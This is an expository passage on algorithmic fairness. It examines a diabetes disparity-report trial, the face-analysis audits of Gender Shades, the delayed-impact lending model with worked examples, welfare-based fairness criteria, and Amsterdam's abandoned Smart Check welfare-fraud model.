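A better test would tell people about a disparity that their decisions might affect, and compare them with similar people who were not told. Researchers in Massachusetts had run such a test in medicine more than a decade earlier.

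### A trial of disparity reports in diabetes care

Sequist, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural competency training and performance reports to improve diabetes care*, wanted to improve the health of Black patients with diabetes. Their trial ran from June 2007 to May 2008 and involved 124 clinicians in 31 primary care teams, who treated 2,699 Black and 4,858 white patients. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning the researchers randomly assigned whole teams to a new program or to usual practice. If they had assigned individual clinicians, those in the program could have passed on what they learned to teammates in the comparison group.

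Clinicians in the program received monthly reports on how well their Black and white patients were doing on blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure. They were also trained to care for patients from different cultures. According to NEJM Clinician, the training lasted two days for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one day for physicians, and it included meetings with Black patients.

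The program made clinicians more aware of racial disparities in diabetes care across their medical group. At the end, 82% of participants acknowledged these disparities, compared with 59% of other clinicians, but the program did not make the participants' Black patients healthier.

| Share of patients meeting the target | White patients at the start | Black patients at the start | Black patients after a year, program | Black patients after a year, usual practice |
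|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 46% | 40% | 48% | 45% |
| LDL cholesterol | 55% | 43% | 48% | 49% |
| Blood pressure | 32% | 24% | 23% | 25% |

None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. The share of Black patients with well-controlled blood sugar rose from 40% to 48% in the program's teams, but most of that rise also happened in the usual-practice teams. Without that baseline, the whole rise would seem to be due to the program.

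One possible reason for the failure is that clinicians had no obvious omission to correct. According to NEJM Clinician, Black and white patients had received similar care at the start, including blood sugar tests. If doctors were already ordering the tests, the gap probably came partly from things a monthly report could not change, such as whether patients could afford their medicines or a better diet.

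The trial covered one medical group for one year, so it might have missed a small or slow benefit. It also can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the training. Little monitoring took place in New York, which fits the result there, but that explanation doesn't work for the trial because clinicians certainly received the information and most of them believed it.

### Naming companies for their errors

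The best-known evidence for monitoring is historical and comes from commercial face-analysis products of 2017 and 2018. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how often products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misidentified a person's gender from a photograph. All three were least accurate for darker-skinned women, and the paper named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' products again, along with products from two companies that the first audit had not named.

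| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies narrowed the gap by reducing their errors on darker-skinned women rather than by making more errors on lighter-skinned men. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men had been below 1% in the first audit.

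This is good evidence that publicity can work, though weaker than a randomized trial. There are no earlier figures for Kairos and Amazon, so they may have been improving too. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers had used, and may have improved more on those than on faces in general. The study measured errors on a benchmark, so it doesn't show whether anyone with darker skin was better off. Someone the police are trying to identify from a photograph, for example, might be worse off with a more accurate system.

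Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that diagnosis is one of the proper roles of computing research. By diagnosis they mean measuring a social problem and showing how it appears in technical systems. They accept that a diagnosis is not a cure, but a study can be useful without providing both, since someone else may be better placed to act on the findings. This is a fair reply to Kim and colleagues, who criticize papers for stopping at exposing inequities.

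The argument is particularly strong for hiring. A woman rejected by a hiring tool knows only about her own case. Only someone with data on many applicants can discover that the tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, and without that information she has little basis for a complaint or a lawsuit.

### When measurement leads to change

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could retrain the products that made the errors. The results were public, so customers could compare the companies' products. The Massachusetts clinicians received regular, detailed reports but probably controlled only some of the causes of their patients' poor results. Employers in New York mostly rent their software, so they can't retrain it. They could change how they use it or switch to another product, but the easiest response to a bad audit was often to keep quiet about it.

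Measurement therefore seems most likely to lead to change when the people who receive the results can address the causes, and when hiding or ignoring a bad result is worse for them than fixing it. This is an inference from three very different cases, but it fits the reforms researchers have proposed for laws like New York's. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a public archive, which would make missing or altered audits easier to notice. Wright and colleagues want such laws to cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight an employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any such number would be arbitrary and blunt.

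Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York City's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as Cunningham and Witt explain, so a disparity there can itself be a violation. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require bias audits. However, courts there may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test.

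A minimum impact ratio would give employers in New York a stronger reason to act, but they could meet it by levelling down. Cutting the men's selection rate from 50% to 37.5% would raise the women's impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 without giving any more women an interview.

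## A lending model in which equal approval rates can harm the group they favour

An employer can also raise the women's impact ratio by interviewing more women, who lose little if the interviews go badly. But a borrower who defaults often ends up worse off than if the bank had turned her down, so a rule that raises a group's loan approval rate can harm the group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. They wanted to know whether common fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they are meant to protect, which many people had assumed without a rigorous argument.

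### How lending changes a group's credit scores

In the model, a bank approves everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, and it can set different thresholds for two groups. A borrower who repays gains c₊ points, and one who defaults has a change of c₋, which is negative. If the chance of repayment is p, then:

Expected change in score = p·c₊ + (1 − p)·c₋

People the bank refuses keep the same score on average. The change in a group's mean score is therefore the sum of the expected changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the whole group.

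Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a group: improvement (its mean score rises), stagnation (it stays the same) and decline (it falls). They also compare each outcome with a baseline in which the bank only maximizes its profit. A group can improve, but by less than it would have under that baseline.

Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150, and a poorer group has 100 members.

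| People | Chance of repaying | Expected change for each person approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = +52.5 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150 = +7.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 150 = −60 |

The bank approves the likeliest repayers first.

| Number approved | Sum of expected changes | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 × 52.5 = 1,050 | +10.5 |
| 50 | 1,050 + 30 × 7.5 = 1,275 | +12.75 |
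| 80 | 1,275 − 30 × 60 = −525 | −5.25 |

A borrower's expected change in score is zero when her chance of repaying is two in three. The group's mean score therefore rises until the bank has approved 50 people, and each further approval lowers it. At about 71 approvals the mean is back where it started, and any more approvals take it below that level. Liu and colleagues call this hill-shaped relationship the outcome curve.

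If the bank would otherwise approve 20 people in the group, a parity rule would help the group if it raised the number to 50 but harm the group if it raised the number to 80.

### Why the size of the groups matters

A parity rule requires equal approval rates across groups but does not set the rate. The bank will choose whichever common rate is most profitable.

Suppose the bank earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $400 on each default. It expects to make money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, so without a parity rule it approves 20 people in the poorer group. In a richer group, 80% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.4 chance, so the bank approves 80% of the group. The effect of a parity rule then depends on the size of the richer group.

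| Size of richer group | Bank's policy | Poorer group: approved | Poorer group: mean score | Richer group: approved | Richer group: mean score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Maximize profit | 20% | +10.5 | 80% | +42 | $9,000 |
| 200 | Equal approval rates | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +26.25 | $4,500 |
| 900 | Maximize profit | 20% | +10.5 | 80% | +42 | $37,000 |
| 900 | Equal approval rates | 80% | −5.25 | 80% | +42 | $29,500 |

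If the richer group has 200 people, raising the common approval rate by one percentage point means two more loans there and one more in the poorer group. Above 50%, the two loans would earn the bank $100 in total and the other would lose it $200, so the bank stops at 50%. If the richer group has 900 people, the same increase earns $450 there, which outweighs the $200 loss, so the bank raises the rate to 80%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's usual rate would lower the disadvantaged group's scores, equal approval rates will lower them whenever that group is a small enough share of the population.

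Another common criterion, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Neither this criterion nor equal approval rates for whole groups is always better. Equality of opportunity is safer in some settings, but Liu and colleagues show that it can also lead to too much lending. With 900 people in the richer group, this bank would approve about 85 people in the poorer group under this criterion, lowering their mean score by 8.4 points. In other settings, the criterion makes the bank lend to fewer disadvantaged people than it otherwise would.

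Maximizing profit, by contrast, never causes a decline in this model. This follows from the assumption that the bank is more cautious than its borrowers need to be. A default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, while the borrower loses only twice what she gains by repaying. This is plausible for an ordinary bank, which can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. The assumption would not hold for a lender whose fees are so high that it profits from loans that hurt its customers.

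### What the credit-score data showed

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data included people's race and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers compared Black and white borrowers, treating them as 18% and 82% of the population. They used the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150 points as in the example.

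When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the mean score of the Black group, while equality of opportunity and profit maximization both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, none of the three policies caused a decline. A bank that loses more on each default lends less to begin with, so a parity rule can increase lending further before it does harm.

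The repayment records were real, but the changes in credit scores were assumed, and no bank changed its lending. The study is good evidence that equal approval rates could harm Black borrowers under plausible conditions, but it doesn't show that such a rule has harmed anyone.

### Reaching parity by refusing good borrowers

The bank in the example can also harm people in the richer group. When that group has 200 people, the bank equalises approval rates by refusing 60 of them who each have a 90% chance of repaying. Unless the bank has a fixed sum to lend, this is levelling down, because it could have made the poorer group's 30 extra loans without refusing those 60 people.

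Developers could reach parity without levelling down by raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's level. But as Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, this would reduce accuracy more, because it would mean changing predictions that the model is more confident about.

To see whether levelling down happens in practice, they ran the standard tutorial examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn (with small modifications) and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With each of the three parity metrics they tried in Fairlearn, the software narrowed the gap by raising the rate for one sex and lowering it for the other. The IBM example did the same. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups in the share of true cases detected, but did so by detecting fewer in every group.

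A loss to one group counts as levelling down when it doesn't benefit another group, as when a cancer is missed in a white patient. But if a college has 500 places, admitting fewer students from one group lets it admit more from another. Someone might also accept some levelling down for the sake of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such justifications and conclude that they rarely apply to current uses of machine learning, and that fairness researchers don't do the measurement or analysis needed to support them.

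### Judging decisions by their effect on welfare

If closing a gap can leave people worse off, an obvious alternative is to measure their welfare. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) define a group's welfare as the number of its members who get a favorable decision, and examine what happens as developers gradually reduce the gap they will tolerate between groups.

Hu and Chen's proofs concern support vector machines, classifiers that separate favorable from unfavorable cases with a boundary. As the fairness constraint tightens, the boundary moves, and people cross it one at a time in either direction. A small tightening may make the classifier fit its data less well without changing anyone's decision. A larger one may leave both groups with fewer favorable decisions. Hu and Chen illustrated this on the Adult Income dataset, where the welfare of women and men rose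 and fell as the constraint tightened.

Anyone who always prefers the stricter constraint will therefore sometimes choose a result that is worse for both groups and for the organization using the classifier. This violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that says an option worse for everyone can't be the better choice. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

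Hu and Chen's measure also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' credit-score measure. Hu and Chen count every approval as a benefit, so by their measure the poorer group is better off with 80 approvals than with 50, but by the credit-score measure it is much worse off. Researchers who agree that welfare matters more than parity can therefore still disagree about which policy the bank should adopt.

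In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. If the bank approved everyone with at least a two-in-three chance of repaying, it would approve 50% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer one, leaving a gap of 30 percentage points. Mean scores would rise by 12.75 points in the poorer group and 42 points in the richer one, the largest increase possible for each. With 900 people in the richer group, the bank would earn $35,500, or $6,000 more than under equal approval rates.

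Liu and colleagues similarly suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's expected improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, giving up $1,500 would be enough. A profit-maximizing bank would not choose this policy, because its profit is highest with a threshold of 80%. Someone still has to decide whose interests should set the threshold.

Accurate estimates can require information that many people would rather exclude. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women typically reoffend less than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk and lead to harsher decisions about them. A bank can also discriminate by using too little information. If it judged people only by neighborhood, it could deny loans to creditworthy people in poor areas even though its scores were right on average for each race. Corbett-Davies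 and Goel accept exceptions to applying a single threshold to everyone, including in lending, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

### Inequality and the choice of objective

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, think these exceptions are close to the central problem. Like Green, they object that most fairness criteria do not account for inequalities outside the algorithm. They add that the criteria omit inequality within each group and allow any difference that follows from "merit", which in practice means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict.

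Kasy and Abebe used the COMPAS records to show how fairness and equality can diverge. They compared the actual risk scores with two hypothetical alternatives and estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under each. Their fairness criterion was predictive parity, which requires high-risk labels to be right equally often for Black and white defendants.

| Scores used | High-risk labels that were right: Black / white defendants | Mean days in jail: Black / white defendants | Gap in days |
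|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower for Black defendants, one point higher for white | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves with each row of the table, but the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the adjusted scores and the actual ones. The gap hardly changes with perfect prediction by Kasy and Abebe's own figures, although they write that inequality between the races grows there too. Inequality among defendants overall does grow, with the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time rising from 25 to 60 days.

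The estimates assume that the records include everything that affects both a defendant's score and the time spent in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The estimates also count only the defendants' time. Perfect prediction would presumably prevent some crimes, and the interests of the people who would have been victims should count too.

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose the algorithm's objective. They suggest using decisions to infer how much the decision-maker cares about each person. When the bank in the example refuses the 30 people with a 0.7 chance of repaying, it avoids an expected loss of $50 on each and denies each an expected gain of 7.5 points. It therefore values a point on their credit scores at less than $6.67. This figure doesn't show whether the bank is right, but it is a specific value that regulators and borrowers can dispute.

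### How far the results depend on assumed costs

Supporters of parity rules can reasonably reply that the rules help when a bank lends too little. If the bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group will repay, it will refuse people who would benefit from a loan. Liu and colleagues show that a parity rule is then less likely to cause a decline. They also mention an earlier labor market model by Hu and Chen, in which a parity rule for temporary jobs eventually produced equality in permanent ones.

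The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the parity rule would help the group, because approving 80 people would raise its mean score by 16.5 points, while approving 20 would raise it by only 12.

The assumption that a refusal does no harm matters just as much. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a credit score slightly, and they show how to add such a harm to the model. With the original numbers, approving 80 people would be better for the group than approving 20 if each refusal did more harm than losing 26.25 points. Few refusals would lower a credit score by that much, but someone who can't borrow to repair her car may lose her job, which she would probably think worse than losing 26 points.

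A credit score may therefore not be the right thing to measure. A mean also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Among the 30 least reliable borrowers the bank approves to reach 80, about 12 would repay and gain 75 points each, while about 18 would default. Whether the bank should lend to them depends on how to weigh the gains against the losses, and on whether people should be free to take the risk.

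Researchers have made these choices differently. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) reviews several welfare-based approaches and finds that they define people's utility differently, though several add it up. Kasy and Abebe put such decisions in "Step 0" of their guide to auditing algorithms, where an auditor has to choose, before any analysis, which outcome matters, how to measure inequality or welfare, and whose outcomes to include.

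A welfare measure therefore involves a value judgement, just as a parity metric does. Its advantage is that it concerns what happens to people, which a lender could later check.

### Effects over many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending, but this year's defaults affect who can borrow next year. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) models many rounds, training a lending system under different objectives and tracking who receives loans over time. When the objective was equality of opportunity, between 15% and 26% of people in each group never got a loan, and the disadvantaged group stopped applying. When it was equality of outcome, which rewards the system for wealth created across a group, almost everyone got a loan at some point. Approval rates can be nearly equal between groups even if the same wealthy people in each group keep getting the loans, which a parity metric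 would not reveal.

The simulation looks more like support for the delayed-impact result, though the paper presents it as a refutation. Liu and colleagues had shown that equal approval rates can do harm and suggested pursuing good outcomes directly, and the simulation did well when its objective was an outcome.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated lending with invented data and concluded that a one-time correction may not be enough. Lenders may have to adjust their fairness constraints periodically, and closing the gaps may also require changes in education and employment. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes research in which parity rules made everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms had less reason to invest in accurate models. This harm would not show up in the bank example because it assumes that the bank's estimates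 stay equally accurate under any rule.

Since the answer depends on many assumptions, it makes sense to test which ones matter before deploying a system. *FairSense* (2025) does this for lending. It simulates how approval rates and mean credit scores for Black and white applicants change over time, and examines how much the results depend on the system's design. It also tracks the bank's profit, so developers can see what a fairer policy would cost.

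Simulations can't show what happened to real borrowers. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also found that some fairness constraints make certain subgroups significantly worse off. Baumann contrasts these with a system he helped build with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which was designed from the start to distribute rental assistance more effectively.

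Developers can also include later effects in the training objective. With the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), they search for the most accurate model whose estimated delayed impact stays within limits they set. They need a measure of how each person fared after the previous model's decision. A bank usually knows whether its borrowers repaid but rarely knows what happened to the people it refused.

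## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city found that the first version was biased, corrected it, and in 2023 tried the corrected model on live cases to see how it treated real people. The trial went badly, and Amsterdam gave up on the model. The city gave journalists its code and documents, and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the people involved saw the project.

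### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, using risk profiles that an algorithm had helped build. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated an applicant's education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

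When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds no evidence of wrongdoing.

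Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, not to decide who got welfare. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, one enforcement officer checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a second investigates if it does, and an employee from another department makes the decision.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The aim of avoiding bias concerned only how investigations were divided between groups. Investigating fewer people comes close to a proactive equity goal as defined earlier, because nearly all welfare applicants are poor and fewer needless investigations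 would improve their position however the remaining ones were divided.

### Fifteen characteristics and 3,400 old cases

The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including previous applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic group. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributed to a score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

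The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. One problem was that the model learned from staff judgments about which cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these judgments were open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to suspect one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias. Leaving out nationality would not prevent this. For example, if recent migrants move house more often than other people, the number of addresses a person has had partly indicates whether they are a migrant.

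The second problem was that people who had already been investigated were not typical applicants. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### Which group did the first model wrong?

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four bias metrics.

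| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

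The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by three of the four metrics, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. A larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged as suspicious were flagged wrongly. Fairness metrics conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency. Wanting to spread the burden is a sensible reason to care about false positives, but it supports using the false positive rate at least as well. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data did not need investigating, compared with about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch group therefore had a smaller share of people the model could wrongly flag, which made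 its false positive share look moderate. The gap between the groups is 4 percentage points on the city's metric and 18 on the false positive rate.

Equalizing the city's metric across the two groups would not have removed the second gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. A city that wants applicants who do not need investigating to face the same risk, whatever their nationality, should equalize the false positive rate.

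The first model failed the city's test anyway. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few developers do. Unlike the first model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than they were.

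### Reweighting by nationality

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They reweighted the training cases, as the engineers did in the invented city.

| Past case | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Counts for more | Counts for less |
| Not worth investigating | Counts for less | Counts for more |

After this change, the training data linked being a non-Western applicant less strongly with needing investigation. The correction worked on the city's metric, as the share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more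 equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

However, the team had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. A poor model can improve on several metrics at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they need investigating.

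Full-time parents also did worse after the reweighting. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for them than for other applicants, and the difference grew. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found the problem by asking for results by parenthood as well as by age, gender and nationality.

A likely explanation is that the model had no information about nationality. Reweighting could change its scores only by changing how much weight it gave to characteristics such as assets, addresses and previous benefits. Any such change also affects everyone else with those characteristics. If parents resemble Western applicants in some of these ways, a correction that raises scores for Western applicants will also raise scores for parents.

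There is evidence that reweighting does not usually do this. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested several mitigation methods on US census data. Where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex, Tomar checked whether groups defined by both, such as Black women, did worse. This happened in about a third of cases for reweighing and another method that changes the training data. It happened in 55% of cases when Tomar reran the unmodified model with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of data. When separate thresholds were set for each group, the figure was 94%, although most of those models had lost too much accuracy for an auditor to recommend them.

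Some of the change for Amsterdam's parents may therefore come from the variation that any retraining produces. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its results when it reran them for the journalists, which is another reason not to read much into one comparison. Even if the cause was chance, a parent whom the new model wrongly flagged would be no better off.

### What happened in the pilot

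In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on incoming applications, now with real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to reduce the number of investigations. The applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those that caseworkers picked. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

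Accounts differ on how closely the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison on the same applications was possible. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked the label the model had given. An officer who has already seen that label can't judge the application independently. The finding that the model was no better than caseworkers therefore probably relies on their record from before the pilot, when the applicants may have been different.

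openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a rosier version, in which the pilot had "positive results" on the chosen metrics and political concerns ended the project. This is hard to square with the other evidence, unless it refers to the tests before the pilot.

The increase in investigations matters at least as much as the bias, which has been the focus of most of the debate since. Even if the model had passed the city's fairness test by wrongly flagging the same share of every group, it would have put more people through needless investigations than the process it replaced.

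### Why did the results change?

The threshold is part of the explanation. The developers trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, then used it on ordinary applicants, few of whom did. Among Dutch applicants, the first version flagged roughly 50% of those who needed investigating and roughly 30% of those who didn't.

| 1,000 applicants | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
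|---|---|---|---|
| Half need investigating | 250 | 150 | 38% |
| 5% need investigating | 25 | 285 | 92% |

The real pilot did not go this badly, but the example shows why a threshold that suits one population can be much too low for another. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

The bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold would not obviously have fixed it. The reweighting was based on old investigations, and the city had checked it on applications from 2021 and 2022. If the people applying in 2023 differed in their assets, housing or benefit history, a correction that suited the earlier applicants could have been too large for the new ones. That would explain why a bias against non-Dutch applicants became a bias against Dutch ones. It explains the change for women and men less well, since the team had not tried to correct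 for sex.

Chance could explain some of the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. For a 22% difference to be clearly more than chance, the model would have had to wrongly flag more than 300 people, or about a fifth of all applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Showing definitively that it was would also have been hard with so few applications.

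The measurements may also be biased. An application counts as wrongly flagged when city staff investigate it and decide that it didn't deserve investigation. If staff look harder at non-Dutch applicants, they will find more problems and record fewer wrong flags for that group, which will make Dutch applicants seem unfairly treated. This could explain why both the caseworkers and the pilot model appeared to be biased against Dutch nationals. To rule it out, the city would need to know how often each group's applications contain errors, including applications that nobody suspected.

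### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project altogether in the autumn of 2024.

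The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, but the true figure is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. The projected savings would have covered this in about three months, but they depended on the model finding errors better than caseworkers did, which the pilot did not confirm. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to contact people in person.

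Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this and pointed out that stopping the model was also a decision to use a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

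This argument would be stronger if Smart Check had done better. In the pilot, it flagged more people than the caseworkers did, was no better at finding errors, and seemed to be biased against the same groups. Keeping it would have meant more investigations of applicants and, as far as anyone can tell, no more fairness. Berkers and Chen make a stronger case about what should have come next. The city learned of its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model and wanted a baseline for comparison, so it had less reason to keep measuring that bias once it dropped the model.

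### Should the city have built it at all?

The strongest opposition came from people the model would have screened. The Participation Council is a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and it remained unconvinced after two further meetings. Its members persuaded the developers to use fewer characteristics and to exclude some that could cause bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

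None of these objections depended on the bias metrics. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said it had wanted to know whether the system would benefit recipients. When the journalists suggested that the existing process discriminated too, she agreed and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients.

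Their priorities resemble those of the parents and others in Stapleton and colleagues' research on child-welfare algorithms. In both cases, officials asked how to make a prediction fairer, while the people affected wanted the agency to change how it treated them once it had contacted them or they had contacted it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to both the idea and the method. He argued that reweighting might remove the bias against migrants as a whole but leave one against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. This resembles Smola and Smola's proof that no finite list of metrics can certify a model as fair in the most demanding sense. But his argument alone isn't enough to reject the model, because caseworkers could have the same biases, and theirs would be even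 harder to detect. His better point is that the city could have used its data for something else, such as finding people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved of Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. That fear was understandable after what had happened to the childcare parents. But the council's fifteen members, some of them professional advocates, may not speak for the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare, and other residents also have an interest in the city paying benefits only to people who qualify. The council's opposition was still a good reason for elected politicians to discuss the project before the developers had spent years on it, even though it did not settle whether the city should go ahead.

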